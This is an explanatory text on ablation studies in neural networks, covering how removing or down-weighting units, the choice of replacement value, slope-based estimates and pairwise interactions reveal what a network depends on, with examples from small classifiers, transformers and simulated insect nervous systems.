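# Removing important units from small neural networks: what the failures show about dependence

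## Units, removal and dependence in a network

Ablation is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. A researcher switches off one part of a trained network, runs the network again on the same inputs, and records what gets worse. The idea comes from physiology, where experimenters have long inferred a brain region's function from what an animal can no longer do without it. Switching off a part takes only a line or two of code, but interpreting the result is difficult because the harm depends on how that part connects to everything else. Removing a part that contributes a lot can have no visible effect if another part does the same work. In a network of ten parts, a researcher can try every combination of removals and compare the results with the network's connections. Large language models are far too big for that, so conclusions drawn from a few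 removals rely heavily on patterns that are clear in small networks.

### Neurons, layers and loops

The basic element of a network is the artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers x₁ … xₖ, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant (the *bias*, b), and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's *activation*. A common choice of f is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. A *layer* is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. Hidden layers are those between the input and the output.

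In a *feed-forward* network, signals travel from layer to layer in one direction. The network produces its output after a fixed number of steps, and removing a neuron can affect only what is downstream of it. A *recurrent* network contains loops, through which some activations return as inputs at the next time step, so removing a neuron can also affect the neurons that used to send it input.

A *unit* is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off by itself. The smallest is a neuron. Larger units include attention heads, which are components of language models, and expert blocks, which are sub-networks that sit in parallel. A model uses only a few of its expert blocks for each word.

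### How a transformer adds up its answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this stream as the sum of the token's initial representation and the output of every layer so far. Two kinds of unit add to it. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. A neuron in an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward block inside each layer) works on one token at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by a fixed list of weights.

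Removal is easy to define when units' outputs are added together, since deleting a unit means leaving out one term of the sum. The terms still depend on one another, because later units compute their outputs from the stream as earlier units have left it, so removing a head changes what later units receive. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction for its own experiments, in which ablating a component removes both its direct contribution to the final scores and its effect on all later layers.

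Those final scores are the *logits*, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The *logit margin* is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a competing answer, for instance "Paris" minus "Rome" after "The capital of France is". *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) justifies using this difference on the grounds that it equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total. A margin of 2 means the correct answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the competing one, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

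*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts running text. For a text of N tokens it is P(text)^(−1/N), the inverse of the probability that the model gives the text, normalized per token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a language with three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on "red red red red blue", as if it faced three equally likely choices at each step. A model that gives red 0.8 and blue 0.1 has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text. They warn that perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, which a damaged model and its intact original always have. Because perplexity averages over the whole text, removing a unit that matters only for closing brackets will hardly change it, even though the logit margin on a few well-chosen prompts might fall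 sharply.

### Removing a unit

Ablating a unit means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measuring the change in behaviour. Zero is the simplest such value. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* multiplies each component's output by a gate, which is 1 in normal running and 0 when the component is removed. The learned weights do not change, so setting the gate back to 1 restores the original network exactly.

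The *damage* is the loss of performance after a unit is removed, and it needs a stated measure. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small feed-forward network to recognise handwritten digits. It had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. They silenced a neuron by setting its incoming weights to zero, which works because they had trained the network without biases; a neuron with a positive bias would have kept producing a constant output. Removing unit 3 of the first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%, so the unit would seem harmful if accuracy on fives were the only measure.

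For over two hundred years, physiologists have destroyed tissue to learn its function, according to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018). They use such experiments to look for specialised regions and also for resilience, since brains often go on working after serious injury. Lillian and colleagues looked for both in a network that steered a robot's metal loop along a bent wire. They divided the neurons of one late layer into ten groups and deleted one group at a time. Each deletion shifted the steering in a consistent direction, but only a few shifted it by much, and none abolished a movement altogether. The parallel with brains has limits. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing a single neuron in living tissue is technically hard, while in an artificial network the experimenter knows every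 connection and can record every activation after any deletion.

Watching what a unit responds to may not show how much the network depends on it, which is a reason to remove units and measure the effect. Barrett and colleagues review an experiment on image classifiers that compared the two approaches. How selectively a neuron responded to one class of image had little relation to how much accuracy fell when that neuron was removed.

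Two practices related to ablation have similar names. *Pruning* deletes units to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs, while keeping as much performance as possible. It shares tools with ablation (the relevance score that Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s has been used for both), but it only requires knowing that a unit is expendable, not why. In the *ablation study* of machine-learning papers, researchers remove a design feature, retrain the system from scratch and compare the results. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, is usually credited with introducing the word "ablation" to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Lillian and colleagues object that changing a network's structure in this way resembles a parameter search more than a biological ablation.

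Retraining a network after removing units hides how much it depended on them. Meyes and colleagues deleted a quarter of the filters (small pattern detectors) in one layer of VGG-19, a large image classifier. Retraining with a single pass through the training data brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the original. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the layer's filters, retraining brought accuracy to within four points. Comparing retrained networks would have put the value of those filters near zero, because retraining shows what a design can do without. The original trained network still relied on them, and ablation without retraining shows that reliance.

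### Three wirings

Suppose a network does a job perfectly and scores 1, where 0 means complete failure. Three small arrangements of units show how much the meaning of "important" can vary.

In the first network, everything depends on unit A, which passes the input to B and C. B and C each handle half of the cases. In the second, A and B carry the same signal, and the output is correct if the signal arrives from either one. In the third, A and B are in series, with A feeding B and B feeding the output.

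| Wiring | A removed | B removed | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feeds B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A or B is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A feeds B, B feeds the output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing only A does not distinguish the first wiring from the third. Removing units one at a time would make it look as if the second network used neither A nor B, since neither removal does any damage, but deleting both would destroy the network. The single damages add up to 0 for the interchangeable pair and 2 for the series pair, although losing the whole job counts as only 1. Researchers call the difference between the joint damage and the sum of the single damages the interaction, and Shapley values are one rule for dividing the credit among the units.

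Part of the difficulty is that "important" can refer to either of two properties, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their necessity score is the fraction of performance lost when a set of units is ablated. Their sufficiency score is the fraction that remains when everything outside the set is ablated. Each of two interchangeable units has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. A unit in series has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, as does the shared unit A of the first wiring, which has no effect without B and C to pass its signal on. A single removal measures only necessity. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which removes attention heads from reasoning models, accordingly treats a large drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

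Trained networks rarely fit these descriptions exactly, but some come close. In the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, unit 12 came nearest to being a unit that everything depends on. Removing it lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, more than removing any other single unit. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, but barely fell on several others. Removing unit 6 lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. The same network also had partly interchangeable units. For one pair, more than half of the images of the digit 6 were classified correctly when either unit was removed alone, but incorrectly when both were removed.

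The standard example of series dependence comes from language models. After the text "red fox ran red fox", a good guess at the next word is "ran". In the two-layer transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, making this guess takes two attention heads. A head in the first layer marks each position with the preceding word, so the position of "ran" is marked with "fox". A head in the second layer, the *induction head*, starts from the latest "fox", finds the position marked "fox" and raises the score of the word there, "ran". Both heads are needed, because the second relies on the first head's marks to find a match and nothing else uses those marks.

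However, damage alone does not prove that two units form a chain. If A and B sit side by side and feed a third neuron that fires only when both are active, removing either one also causes complete failure. Changing a single number can make the pair interchangeable. Suppose A and B each send a 1 when active, and the third neuron fires whenever its weighted sum plus bias is above zero. With weights of 1, it needs both signals if the bias is −1.5 but only one if the bias is −0.5. To tell a chain from side-by-side units, a researcher has to check whether B's activation changes when A is turned off, which happens only in the chain.

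### Why the test bed is small

Each unit is either kept or removed, so a network of n units has 2ⁿ possible removals, counting the intact network. Ten units give 1,024 removals, which take 17 minutes to test at one second each. At the same rate, the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer of the digit network would take 12 days, and 40 neurons about 35,000 years. With 300 units, the count passes 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers who work on large models must therefore choose which removals to try, usually single units and a few groups. The table above shows how much such a choice can miss.

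A small network can still do a practical task. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that sorts sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The model has sixteen attention heads, and the paper identifies six of them as the circuit that does the classifying. Sixteen heads can be removed in 65,536 different combinations, so testing them all would take about 18 hours at one second each.

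Small networks are useful because researchers can test them exhaustively and check the results against a known answer. In principle researchers know the wiring of every artificial network, since they can print out all of its weights. But Barrett and colleagues note that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 and small by later standards, already had 60 million parameters, and researchers cannot tell from a list that long which units stand in series and which can replace each other. In a network of ten neurons, a person can set the weights by hand, or read them off after training, and predict what each removal ought to do. If the experiment then suggests a different wiring, the method of inference is wrong.

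Elhage and colleagues chose small models for a similar reason. To follow every path from input to output, they studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers, whereas GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers with both attention heads and MLPs. Induction heads, however, appeared only in models with at least two attention layers, because one head cannot build on the output of another in the same layer.

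## Measuring one unit: removal, down-weighting and replacement values

To remove one unit and measure what gets worse, a researcher has to choose how far to turn the unit down, what value the rest of the network receives in its place, and which measure of performance to use. Any of these choices can make the same unit look useless or indispensable, even in a network with no redundancy.

### Relevance as a difference in error

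Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to trim small networks down to the units that mattered, and they began with the reasons why a unit's outgoing weights are a poor guide. Large weights can cancel each other in the next layer. The neurons that receive them may be saturated, which means that they already sit near their maximum or minimum output and barely respond to more input. Those neurons may also have only weak connections onward. And if a unit gives nearly the same output for every input, a constant bias could replace it, however large its weights. They therefore compared the network with and without the unit, and called the difference the unit's *relevance*:

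ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

E is the network's error over the training set, so ρᵢ is the damage measured by error. Computing it takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. This is easy with ten neurons, but the language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each had between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

To find something cheaper, Mozer and Smolensky put a coefficient α on each unit's output, so that the output of a neuron j in the next layer becomes

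oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ)

where oᵢ is the output of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, and f is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function. The coefficient is a gate that can also stand between 0 and 1, which down-weights the unit instead of removing it. Relevance is then E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1).

The derivative of the error at α = 1 is the limit of the ratio

[E(αᵢ = γ) − E(αᵢ = 1)] / (γ − 1)

as γ approaches 1. Mozer and Smolensky assumed that the ratio stays about the same all the way down to γ = 0, where the denominator is −1. This gives the estimate

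ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ, taken at αᵢ = 1

In other words, they measured how fast the error starts to rise as the unit's gate drops from 1, and assumed it would keep rising at that rate until the unit was completely removed. Back-propagation, the procedure that computes derivatives for training, gives this rate for every unit in one backward pass, without moving any gate from 1. The derivative fluctuated a good deal during training, so they smoothed it by adding 0.2 times the latest value to 0.8 times the previous estimate.

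Their first test, the cue-salience problem, had four inputs, one hidden neuron, one output and ten training patterns. Input A matched the output every time, so a network could solve the task with A alone. The numbers below are averages over 100 training runs from different random starting weights.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden neuron | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
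| Relevance, by removal | 5.36 | near 0 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Relevance, by derivative | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations. B's weight is more than a third of A's, yet removing B has almost no effect. Both relevance measures identify A as the important unit, but A's relevance is less than a tenth as large when measured by the derivative as when measured by removal. This is probably because the output saturates. When it is already close to its limit, reducing A's signal slightly barely changes it, even though removing the signal completely has a clear effect.

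In the second test, networks had to produce an output whenever inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. Networks with two hidden neurons learned to use one for the rule and one for the exception. The rule neuron, which accounts for 15 of the 16 possible input patterns, had an estimated relevance of 1.49, compared with 0.17 for the exception neuron, which accounts for one.

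These estimates used the absolute error |t − o|, where t is the target and o the output, although training had minimised the squared error. When Mozer and Smolensky computed relevance from the squared error, the exception neuron wrongly ranked above the rule neuron, at 0.033 to 0.029. The derivative of (t − o)² is proportional to the remaining error, so patterns the network has learned well contribute little to it. The exception is always the last pattern to be learned. Suppose the remaining error is 0.01 on each of the fifteen ordinary patterns and 0.2 on the exception. The ordinary patterns together contribute 15 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.3 to the slope, and the exception contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Removing the rule neuron would still produce large errors on several patterns, so the fault is in the slope estimate, not in the definition of relevance.

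### Where the slope misleads

A one-line network shows how badly the estimate can fail. Let its performance be

y = min(1, 3α)

where α is the gate on its only unit. At α = 1 the curve is flat. The slope is zero, so the estimated relevance is zero, yet at α = 0 the performance is also zero and the network has lost everything. Down-weighting step by step explains the contradiction. Performance stays at 1 for α = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, then falls to 0.6 at α = 0.2 and 0.3 at α = 0.1. All the damage happens below α = 1/3, because the unit normally sends three times as much signal as the network can use.

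Smooth functions behave similarly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which changes by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 although its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. The usual fix, called integrated gradients, is to average the slope along the whole path from removed to intact. For min(1, 3α), the slope is 3 on the lowest third of the path and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 1, which equals the true damage. Ten evenly spaced samples, at α = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, give an average of 0.9.

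Training tends to make the shortcut worse. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that the slope did not reliably predict the effects of removing components from a two-layer transformer once training had converged. Training drives the loss toward a minimum, where the slope is close to zero. Averaging the slope along the path recovered the effects. However, the averaged slope equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps, so their agreement is not evidence about how the network works.

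The slope can also overestimate a component's effect. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) started from a state in which the network still responded strongly and pushed components far enough to reach saturation, so the real response was smaller than the slope predicted. A handful of real interventions were enough to fit a single scaling factor for all the estimates. For moderate pushes, where the slope was already good, the factor raised the share of variance explained from 0.943 to 0.963. Rescaling cannot correct the estimate for the unit in min(1, 3α), because that estimate is zero and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero.

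In language models, this shortcut is called *attribution patching*. It estimates the effect of changing an activation by δ as the slope times δ. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with real replacements in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and the task. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". On this task, one attention head in GPT-2, an early language model, ranked 7th by real replacement but 27th by the slope estimate, which understated its effect 4.4-fold.

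Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the change. The curvature of the neuron under study had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network's response (0.04), and corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates far worse. Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor series for the whole network. For a single gate their correction amounts to

E(0) ≈ E(1) − E′(1) + ½E″(1)

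If one step is too coarse, they divide the path into several. For GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" sentences, one step cut the error from 18% to 12%, and five steps cut it to 3%. For Pythia-410M, another small model, a single step overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. On factual questions, the correction helped little even in the largest models. With Gemma-2-9B, the error fell from 61% to 57%.

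The correction also fails on min(1, 3α) if it uses one step, since the second derivative at α = 1 is zero too. Five steps start at α = 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the last starts where the curve is steep, so the estimate is 0.6 of the actual damage. The slope is therefore useful for shortlisting units in a large model, but it may miss a unit whose effect has saturated. In a network of ten units it is unnecessary, because actually removing each unit takes very little compute.

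### Partial injury in a simulated moth

Down-weighting is also a rough model of injury, since damaged neurons often keep firing at a lower rate. *Built to Last* (Delahunt, Maia and Kutz, 2018) compares partial injury with removal in a simulation of the moth's sense of smell. About 30,000 receptor neurons in the antennae feed some 60 clusters of cells. Each cluster passes its signal through about five projection neurons, and a final readout neuron gives the moth's response to an odour.

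The partial injury imitated the swellings that a physical shock leaves along nerve fibres. Of the injured neurons, 15% went on firing normally, 35% lost half their firing rate, 35% fell silent, and 15% kept roughly 70% of their rate. The share of the signal that survives is therefore

0.15 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.43

Injuring a neuron removes 57% of its signal on average, and silencing it removes all of it, so silencing should do 1/0.57 ≈ 1.75 times as much harm. Silencing 20% of the neurons should therefore do about as much harm as injuring 35% of them.

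The prediction held for the receptor neurons, but this is weak evidence because the simulation represents about 500 receptors by one averaged unit and converts the mixed injury into an equivalent amount of removal before applying it. The projection neurons were a real test because the simulation models them one by one. Silencing them did about 50% less harm, relative to partial injury, than the conversion predicted. Delahunt and colleagues suggest that mild damage spread over many neurons distorted the signal more than complete damage to a few.

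They use logic gates as a simple example of how the two kinds of injury can have different effects. Suppose two neurons each send a signal of 1. Silencing one removes the same total signal as halving both. If the next neuron needs at least one signal of 0.6 or more to fire, it still fires when one input is silenced, but not when both are halved to 0.5. If it instead needs both signals to reach 0.4, it still fires when both are halved, but not when one is silenced. Averages work for large pools of interchangeable neurons, but a network of ten specialised units is more like the moth's projection neurons, so a researcher has to weaken its units to find out how that affects the network.

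### What to put in the unit's place

Zero is not always a neutral replacement value. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every input, and the next neuron fires when it receives 5 or more. Setting the unit to zero stops the next neuron from firing on any input, so the unit looks essential. Replacing the unit's output with its average changes nothing, because the average is 5. The network needs the constant 5, but the unit's output carries no information about the input, so a bias of 5 could replace it.

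Researchers commonly use four replacement values to remove information about the current input. In the table, a(x) is the unit's output on input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random.

| Ablation | a(x) becomes |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[a(X′)], the average output over many inputs |
| Resample | a(X′), the output on one random input |
| Optimal | a*, the constant c that minimises E[L(M(X; a = c), M(X))] |

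*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a unit's value with a*, the constant that changes the network's output least. L measures how far apart M(X), the intact network's output, and M(X; a = c), its output with the unit held at c, are. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the unit's mean value and improve it by gradient descent.

The choice matters beyond constant units. Keep the next neuron's threshold at 5 and count how often it responds wrongly after the ablation:

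| Unit's normal output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on every input | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 on 90% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 90% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 100 on 10% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 10% | 90% | 18% | 10% |

In the second row the mean is 9, which keeps the next neuron firing, and this is correct for nine inputs out of ten. In the third row the mean is 10, a value the unit never produces, and it makes the neuron fire on every input when it should fire on only one in ten. Resampling gives the wrong result whenever the random input and the real one belong to different groups, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in both rows.

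Li and Janson explain such differences by separating two kinds of harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the unit's information about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done when the replacement value carries false information. Later units may then respond as though the input were different, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Suppose a network must distinguish two equally common inputs and relies entirely on one unit to do so. If the information is deleted, the network can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the unit instead takes its value for the other input, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the usual logarithmic loss becomes infinite.

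They argue that a measure of importance should count deletion and as little spoofing as possible. Optimal ablation never shows more damage than any other replacement that is independent of the input, because a random replacement value is a mixture of constants. Its expected loss is the average of their losses, which cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant, the one optimal ablation uses. Since all these methods delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute any damage above the minimum to spoofing.

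They measured the excess on "Mary and John" sentences in the smallest GPT-2, removing each of its 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in turn. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage in a typical zero ablation comes from using zero as the replacement value. Mean ablation causes less excess damage, and the mean is the best constant replacement if everything downstream is linear and the loss is the squared distance. Neither condition holds in the threshold examples above.

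Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. It needs a separate optimisation for each unit and task, and some spoofing can remain if every possible value of the unit conveys information to the later layers. It measures how well the rest of the network performs when the unit is replaced by the most helpful constant, which may be much better than its performance after a real fault. Zero is the right value for measuring what happens when a unit goes dead.

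Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a real counterpart of the unit that always outputs 5. It is in a tiny transformer that reports, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are x's. The transformer's weights were compiled from a program rather than trained, so its wiring was known exactly. One connection carries only the position numbers, which are the same for every text. Zeroing that connection removes the numbers and breaks the calculation, but resampling changes nothing because it puts the same numbers back. This difference had distorted an earlier test of three automatic search methods on the same network. The methods used resampling but were scored against a reference circuit defined by zero ablation, so the researchers concluded that all three had missed part of the circuit. When scored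 against a reference circuit defined by resampling, all three were perfect.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the "Mary and John" sentences, mean ablation, with the average taken over similar sentences, tests only the choice between names. Zero ablation also tests the parts of the model that make it produce a name at all. *Thinking Sparks!* similarly splits an attention head's output into an average level and a variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the paper's preliminary experiments, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the paper used zero ablation.

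In large models, the practical effect of the replacement value varies. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference well within the variation between samples of problems. A ranking of heads can be more sensitive to the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by removing them one at a time, looking for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means.

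A mean works as a replacement only if it carries no information about the input under test. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied flyvis, a network that detects motion and copies the wiring of part of the fruit fly's visual system. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's behaviour when every other connection's signal was replaced by its average over the film the network was watching. Such an average removes the changes over time but keeps information about the film. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections, but only three of the 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. In the other 13, the information about the film must have come in through the averages. Using means from other films avoids this problem.

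If a researcher estimates a unit's effect from a derivative, the estimate has to use the same replacement value as the removal. The estimated effect of changing a unit's output from a to c is (c − a) times the derivative. Mozer and Smolensky's gate fixes c at 0. Dhawan individually removed each of the 604 types of connection in flyvis, in ten trained copies of the network, and compared the results with derivative estimates. When the replacement was a mean from other films, estimates built for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For estimates built for zero, the correlation was 0.126. The most important connections still tended to score high with either estimate, but even the estimate built for the mean placed only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20.

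### Overall and class-specific damage

The measure of performance can hide damage, just as a flat slope can. Earlier removals had shown little link between a neuron's selectivity for one class and the overall accuracy lost without it, so some researchers concluded that studying selective neurons was a mistake. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals and recorded the accuracy for each class separately.

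One of their networks, a version of AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

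Selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-hit class well, even though removing the most selective units did the least damage overall. The damage to the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 differences, each measured on 200 images, so chance inflates it somewhat. The classes that suffered were the ones where beds or waterfalls matter, which is better evidence that the effect is real.

For language models, the corresponding comparison is between tasks. Li and Subramani used derivative-based scores to select the most important parts of five models for each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They then removed the parts selected for one task and tested the model on all six. With one of their two scoring methods, removing the attention heads and MLP blocks selected for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing those selected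 for another task. With single MLP neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Without the tests on other tasks, the heads and blocks would have seemed specific to addition or science, but the model needed most of them for every task.

### A protocol for one unit

1. Measure the intact network on inputs that played no part in training, and record performance by class or task as well as overall. Repeat the run to see how much the result varies without any removal. Dhawan measured every removal three times, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable, and disregarded the order of effects close to zero.

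2. Remove the unit, and then do the same to random units of the same kind. Li and Subramani subtract the accuracy after the chosen removal from the accuracy after a matched random one, and divide by the intact accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing five random heads cost about 6% on the school mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of nearly 6, so a single random draw is not enough. In a network of ten units, the control can be all nine others.

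3. Use several replacement values: zero, a mean from separate inputs, resampled values and, where the cost allows, the optimal constant. If zero does great damage and the mean does none, check whether the unit's output is nearly constant. Down-weight the unit in steps as well, for instance with α at 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, to find where the damage begins.

4. Train several copies of the network from different random seeds and repeat the measurements on each. Dhawan silenced the fly's main motion-detecting cells in 50 trained copies of flyvis. In 40 of them, the network then got at most two of eight test films right, but two copies still passed the test. Decide which copies to keep before measuring any removal. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a small language model from eight seeds and excluded three whose perplexity showed that they had not converged. Those three scored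 higher than the other five on a measure of how easily their units could be interpreted, so choosing copies by the clarity of the results would have favoured the broken ones.

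## Removing units in pairs and groups

Removing units one at a time tests only a few of the ways to damage a network. In a network of ten units, the single removals and the intact run cover 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations of intact and removed units. Two wirings that behave differently only in the other combinations give identical results in these 11 tests, but removing units in pairs and larger groups can distinguish them.

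### Three units, eight cases

A hypothetical network scores 1 (success) if unit A and at least one of units B and C are present, and 0 (failure) otherwise.

| Units removed | Units left | Performance | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 1 | 0 |
| A | B, C | 0 | 1 |
| B | A, C | 1 | 0 |
| C | A, B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | C | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | B | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | A | 0 | 1 |
| All three | None | 0 | 1 |

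Removing A alone causes damage of 1, and removing B or C alone causes none. A network in which B and C are idle would give the same three numbers, so a researcher who removed only single units could wrongly conclude that the network depends on A alone. The first four rows of the table don't determine the other four. Each of those could be a success or a failure, so 2⁴ = 16 networks fit the first four rows. If removing a further unit never repairs a damaged network, only two of the 16 remain, the one in the table and the one with idle units. Removing B and C together distinguishes them, because it causes damage of 1 in the first network and none in the second.

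The interaction between two units is the damage from removing both minus the damage from removing each one alone. For B and C, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. For A and B, and for A and C, it is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. For two units in series, where removing either or both causes damage of 1, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

### Reading the wiring from the sign

| Interaction | Joint damage | Wiring it suggests | What else can cause it |
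|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | More than the sum | Redundancy: either unit can do the job | A safety margin that absorbs one loss but not two |
| Zero | Equal to the sum | Separate jobs | A third unit that covers for both, or opposite interactions that cancel |
| Negative | Less than the sum | Series dependence: the job needs both units | A second removal that undoes the harm of the first |

The safety margin can make unrelated units appear to interact when we measure accuracy. Suppose the correct answer leads by a logit margin of 3, and two unrelated units each contribute 2 of it. Removing either one leaves a margin of 1, so the answer stays correct, but removing both leaves −1 and makes it wrong. The interaction is +1 in accuracy but 0 in the margin, where the two contributions add up. Computing interactions on the margin as well as on accuracy is therefore safer.

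Removing a second part of a network can repair the damage caused by removing the first. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found an example in a network of 19 neurons that an evolutionary algorithm had shaped to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. One of its output neurons stood for "no action". An input neuron excited this output, which also inhibited itself through a self-connection. Cutting the self-connection did more harm than cutting any other connection, because "no action" then overrode the other actions and the player froze. Cutting only the excitatory input had no effect. Cutting both restored normal play, because the "no action" neuron no longer received the signal that had driven it too high.

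If freezing counts as a damage of 1, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, the same as for two units in series. The single damages distinguish the two cases, since they are 1 and 1 for the series pair but 1 and 0 here. The same mechanism explains why, in the single removals, deleting the whole "no action" neuron with its 11 connections did no visible harm, even though one of those connections was the most critical in the network. Physiologists call recovery after a second injury the Sprague effect.

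The vocabulary also varies between papers. Fakhar and Hilgetag compute interactions from contributions instead of damages, which reverses the sign for a simple pair, and they call a positive result synergy. Other papers work with damages but use "redundancy" for a joint damage below the sum. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) removed attention heads and a selected set of MLP units from medical language models, separately and together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect fell 24% short of the sum, which the paper interprets as overlap between the two sets. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which reports all seven possible removals for eight triplets of learned features in a model of gene activity, uses the word in the same way. But a joint damage below the sum means that both removals destroy some of the same performance,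 as in a chain, whereas with two true spares the first removal destroys nothing.

Dividing an interaction by the expected sum can also mislead when the sum is small. The largest ratio in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, +0.678, comes from an interaction of only 0.122 divided by a sum of 0.180. The paper bases its conclusion about AlphaMed-8B on the undivided interaction.

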